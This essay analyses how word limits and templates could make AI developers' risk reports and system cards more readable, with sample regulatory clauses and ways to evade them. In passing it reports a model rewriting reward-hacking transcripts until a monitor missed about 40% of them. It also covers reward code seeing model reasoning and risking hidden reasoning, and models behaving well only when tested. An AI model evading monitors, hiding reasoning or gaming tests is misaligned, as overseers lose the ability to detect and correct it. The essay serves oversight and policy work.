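About a third of the update is argument, compared with roughly 5% of the Opus 5 system card. Repetition takes up little space, and hurried readers need the introduction. Sorting by section misses repeated sentences, such as two accounts of the same training error, but there are probably too few to matter. Zvi Mowshowitz complained about having to read the August report (thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*) but found almost all of it "meaningfully new". Documents like these have little padding, so a tight limit would remove content.

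Anthropic puts some of the case in another document, referring readers to the model's 244-page system card for capability results and for what Anthropic observed during training.

### One number, three designs

If the limit were 10,000 words, or 20 regulatory pages, an executive with a veto could read that much in 40 minutes. The limit's effect depends on which words it covers.

A NEPA-style limit would cover the body text and exempt appendices. The update has about 22,900 words of body text, 12,900 more than a 10,000-word limit would allow. Anthropic could comply without cutting anything by relabeling the 35-page section 5, "Evidence", as an appendix. That would leave about 8,300 words in the body.

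The body would then be short, but its readers could miss bad news. In its introduction, Anthropic mentions only "errors" in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and says it does not believe they pose significant risks at this level of capability. Section 5 describes one of these errors, a technical fault that let the reward code see the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Developers try to avoid this because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing. Anthropic says it doesn't know how much the fault affected the model.

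A limit on the whole document would stop Anthropic from using an appendix, but Anthropic would have to cut 15,000 words. Dropping the changelog, contents list, repetition and method would still leave it 8,350 words over. To keep the argument intact, it would then have to cut the evidence from 9,600 words to 1,250, which would leave readers almost no way to check the conclusions. A looser limit of 25,000 words would require no cuts. No single limit works well here, because any limit tight enough to make the argument concise would also remove most of the evidence.

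The third design limits the length of the argument but not the evidence. The developer must index the evidence and state every claim that the conclusion depends on in the limited part. The present argument, introduction and overview come to about 9,600 words. If Anthropic added the main results behind its claims, say 20 results at 40 words each, the total would be 10,400 words, 400 over the 10,000-word limit. Deleting the overview, which largely repeats the introduction in a table, would remove most of the excess. The developer must also report adverse findings in the argument, but the sample clauses below exempt the first 50 words of each finding from the count. The figures assume five such findings at about 40 words each.

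| | Body-text limit | Whole-document limit | Argument limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words cut | 0 | 15,000 | 400 |
| Words moved out of the limited part | 14,600 | 0 | 13,350 |
| Words added | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Total published | 25,000 | 10,000 | 25,600, plus an index |

The body-text limit and the argument limit would move similar amounts of text into the appendix. The main difference is about 2,250 words that only the argument limit would keep in the limited part. About 1,250 of these are background reasoning that would otherwise go into the appendix with the rest of section 5, and the other 1,000 are the results and adverse findings. They make up less than a tenth of the document, but a reader could not judge the conclusion without them.

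Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has some of the features of the third design, though no rule required them. Its section on misalignment is organised around eight numbered claims. It also puts the detailed description of Anthropic's internal monitoring in an appendix, whereas the April update had it in the body.

Numbered claims make weak steps easier to find. Claim 3 in the August report is that unknown, severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence, each of which it says makes the problem only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify the stronger conclusion if they are independent. If each divided the odds by three, all four would divide them by 81. A reader can tell from the contents list alone that the question to ask is whether they are independent. They may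 not be, because if the model can recognise tests and behave well during them, more than one line of evidence could fail at once. Anthropic lists underestimating this ability among the limitations of its analysis.

### Sample clauses

The clauses below illustrate the argument limit and do not come from any law or published proposal. They draw most on the appeals courts' word limits and Wagner's proposed limits on comments. "The reviewer" means whoever must act on the submission, such as a regulator or a company executive who can veto a training run.

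1. **Two files.** A submission consists of an argument and an evidence file. The developer shall file one argument for each decision or reporting period, unless the reviewer decides in advance that separate risks need separate arguments.
2. **Unit.** The argument shall not exceed 10,000 words. Words in headings, footnotes, tables, captions and images count. The reviewer shall publish the software that counts them.
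3. **Exclusions.** The contents list, source citations and index of evidence do not count. Graphs and diagrams do not count, except for the words in them.
4. **Essential claims.** The argument shall state every claim whose failure would change the conclusion, the main result supporting it, and the page of the evidence file that gives the details. The reviewer shall disregard any supporting claim that appears only in the evidence file.
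5. **Adverse findings.** The argument shall report any finding that counts against a claim, next to that claim. This includes results that the developer blames on a faulty test and conclusions of outside evaluators that the developer disputes. The developer may not report such a finding only in the evidence file or an appendix. The first 50 words of each report do not count toward the limit.
6. **Index.** The evidence file has no length limit. Its index shall list every item, the claim it supports or weakens, and whether the public version includes it. If the developer withholds an item, the index shall give the reason.
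7. **Other documents.** If a reader needs another document to follow the argument, the relevant part of that document counts. A developer may rely on an argument that the reviewer has already accepted if it states what has changed since.
8. **Exceptions.** Only the reviewer may allow a longer argument, and only before the developer files it. The developer shall name the claim that does not fit and explain why. The reviewer shall publish the request, the decision, the reason and any new limit within five working days.
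9. **Refusal.** The reviewer may return an over-long submission unread within five working days. The review period starts when the reviewer accepts a submission.
10. **Changes.** The developer shall publish a log of every change it makes after filing. If it learns that an essential claim is false, it shall file a corrected argument within ten working days.

Under clause 5, reporting bad news takes up none of the author's allotted space, which removes the easiest excuse for leaving it out. An author could report the April training error in 38 words: "A technical error let the code that assigns rewards see the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. It may have made the model better at hiding its reasoning. Anthropic does not know by how much."

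Some findings would need more explanation. Anthropic tested part of its training monitor on known examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without properly doing the task, and the monitor caught about 90% of them. Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite some of the caught transcripts so that they looked more innocent. A single attempt never brought a transcript below the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts, and a view of the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the model succeeded with about 40% of the hacks. Anthropic calls this test unrealistically hard for the monitor, because Anthropic does not train the model against it. Under clause 5, Anthropic would have to report the 40% next to its claim that the monitoring is strong, and its explanation would count toward the limit once it had used the free words.

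Disputed conclusions can matter as much as disputed tests. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse on some basic biological capabilities and slightly better on the most advanced ones. Sequitur Research, an outside firm, found large improvements in a separate evaluation (thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI included that evaluation in its card. The clause would require a developer to put the disagreement next to the claim, where a reader of the short argument would see it.

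METR (2026), a March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, is a partial model for the index in clause 6. It lists its evidence under two headings, public and nonpublic, so readers can tell which parts of the review an outsider could repeat. One entry in the contents list of Anthropic's February risk report reads only "Appendix redacted". Readers can see that the appendix exists, but clause 6 would also require the developer to name the claim the appendix supports and say why the public cannot see it.

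Two events this year show the need for clause 10. Mowshowitz reports that on the day OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it softened a passage in the card to say that AI that improves itself might happen someday, rather than that it was coming. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not work on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 contractors held 133 million conversations with the models there. Anthropic had not considered these platforms in its February risk report, and it later raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world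 risk. No length rule could have made the February report include a fault that Anthropic did not discover until April. But the correction appeared in August, about four months after the discovery, and clause 10 would have required one within two weeks if the missing platforms undermined an essential claim.

Only someone with power over the developer can apply Clause 9. A company's leaders could apply it to a safety case before a training run. The EU's AI Office could refuse to start reviewing an overlong report, but the developer might not have to wait for that review before releasing the model. Nobody could apply it to a system card published in the United States.

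### How a drafter would get round the limit

A lawyer for a developer in a hurry would look for ways to comply with the wording without doing the work. Each design has weaknesses, but a reviewer can look for signs of evasion.

**Moving text** defeats the body-text limit completely, as the April update shows. It also threatens the argument limit, because a drafter can hide a step of reasoning among the evidence. One sign of this is a judgement in a place meant for data. In section 5 of the update, for example, Anthropic writes that it believes there is a low risk that overfitting during training has distorted its alignment tests. A reviewer can quickly search an evidence file for phrases such as "we believe", but a careful drafter would avoid them. The reviewer should therefore also pick a few claims at random and check whether the argument makes sense without the evidence file.

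**Splitting the submission** gets around all three designs. If the drafter could file a separate argument for each of the six pathways in the April update, Anthropic could write 60,000 words of argument under a 10,000-word limit, more than twice the length of the original. Reviewers can spot splitting when the same passages recur in several submissions, or when one submission relies on another for its conclusion. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at low "as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report" (Anthropic). Clause 7 allows this because it spares readers from rereading the whole analysis with every release, but the developer would have to explain what is different about the new model. Clause 1 lets the reviewer decide whether to allow a split. For the August report, a reviewer might reasonably allow one argument for each of the three kinds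 of risk it covers (misalignment, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons), or two hours' reading in total.

**Dense tables** help a drafter get around the limit only if the rule excludes tables. The overview of the April update is a table of about 240 words, nearly all of them in sentences, and a drafter could claim that none of them counted under a rule like CEQ's 2020 definition. Full sentences in the cells are a sign of this evasion. Counting every word, as clause 2 does, closes this gap but creates a smaller incentive to invent abbreviations, since "MHS" counts as one word and "misalignment in high-stakes settings" as four. If a reviewer needs a glossary to read the argument, the drafter has probably done this.

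Every frontier model does something new, so a developer can always claim that its case is complex enough for the longer limit. One request proves little, but routine use of the exception would show across many requests, for example if the same reason kept recurring or most submissions used the longer limit. Anthropic published a card about every 24 days last summer, and at that pace a reviewer could see the pattern within a year. Clause 8 also makes the developer name the claim that needs more room, which is harder to copy from one request to the next than a general statement about complexity.

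**A vague summary** is the hardest evasion to catch, because a short argument has to leave things out. The sign is a claim, such as "We identified errors", with no number, no page reference and no stated result that would prove it wrong. By contrast, OpenAI writes in its overview of GPT-6 Astra that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader who doubts that claim can ask about the simulation.

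A precise summary can still mislead, and sometimes only someone with the full record can tell. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, interviewed staff, and read both the public and private versions of the August report. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration" in Anthropic's AI development, and that redactions limited how far it could explain its estimates (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and had it review the August report for honesty. According to the iXBT article, the review described the report as mostly candid, but with one section more reassuring than the full record allowed and the most informative incident missing. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair and published it. A model's review of its own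 developer's report is weak oversight, but this model had access to records that outside readers did not.

The whole-document limit also tempts drafters who run out of room to move evidence into the system card, which has no limit. The submission would then consist mostly of references to another document. A citation in place of a result is a sign that this has happened.

### A template and questions instead of a limit

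Instead of setting a length limit, a regulator could publish a fixed template, with the same headings in the same order for every developer, and give the reviewer a deadline with the right to stop the clock. When the reviewer asked a question, the days until the developer answered would not count against the deadline. Suppose the reviewer has 30 working days and asks three rounds of questions, and the developer takes four days to answer each round. The developer would then get its decision 12 days later than it could have. An unclear submission would therefore mean a longer wait, whatever its length.

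This approach leaves a developer no excuse for omitting anything, and the reviewer can ask for more detail about a strange result without first arguing about a word count. A template can also prompt authors to consider subjects they have overlooked, which a length limit cannot do. If the February risk report had needed a section listing every place where people could use the models, and the safeguards in force there, someone at Anthropic might have noticed the feedback platforms earlier.

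Developers already use parts of this approach voluntarily. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separately covers what its risk reports contain, how they are redacted, and how outside reviewers examine them. But Anthropic writes the policy and can revise it. Mowshowitz, reviewing the earlier version 3.0 (thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*), called flexibility the policy's "fundamental design principle". A template that a developer can change is convenient for the developer, but reviewers can't be sure that an awkward heading will still be there in the next report.

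The outside reviewers have had no power over the timetable either. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review for METR as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review came out on 20 October, 67 days after the report. A heading in Mowshowitz's later post (thezvi, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*) summarizes METR's position as questioning the report's methodology but affirming that the risk is low. A reviewer with the right to pause the timetable could have raised those questions with Anthropic before it published the report.

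The main weakness of relying on questions is that they can make documents longer. Reviewers find it easier to notice a missing subject than to object to an unnecessary one, so a developer that fears delay will try to answer every possible question in advance. Agencies that feared losing in court did much the same with their impact statements. A regulator could reduce the problem by letting reviewers pause the review deadline when an answer is too hard to find, as well as when it is missing, but a busy reviewer may struggle on rather than admit to being lost.

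Reviewers also need skill and time to ask good questions. A small office that receives a 186-page report may not know what to ask, and the developer will have more specialists. A word limit takes less skill and time to enforce, because software can count the words and the author has to decide what to include. But meeting the limit doesn't show whether a short argument is right.

The argument limit and the right to ask questions therefore work better together. A reviewer who has read 10,000 words can use the index to choose a few claims to examine, and can stop the review clock if the evidence doesn't support them. Even regular readers already read selectively. Mowshowitz says much of the material in the GPT-6.2 card has to be there "in case something goes wrong" but looks exactly as one would expect, so he did his best to skip it. A good index would let him check that he had skipped the right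 parts.

If a regulator had to choose between limiting the argument's length and having the right to ask questions and stop the clock, the right would probably be more useful, provided the regulator had enough expert staff to use it. Without such staff, the limit would be better, because a general reader can follow a short argument and notice that a claim has no evidence behind it.
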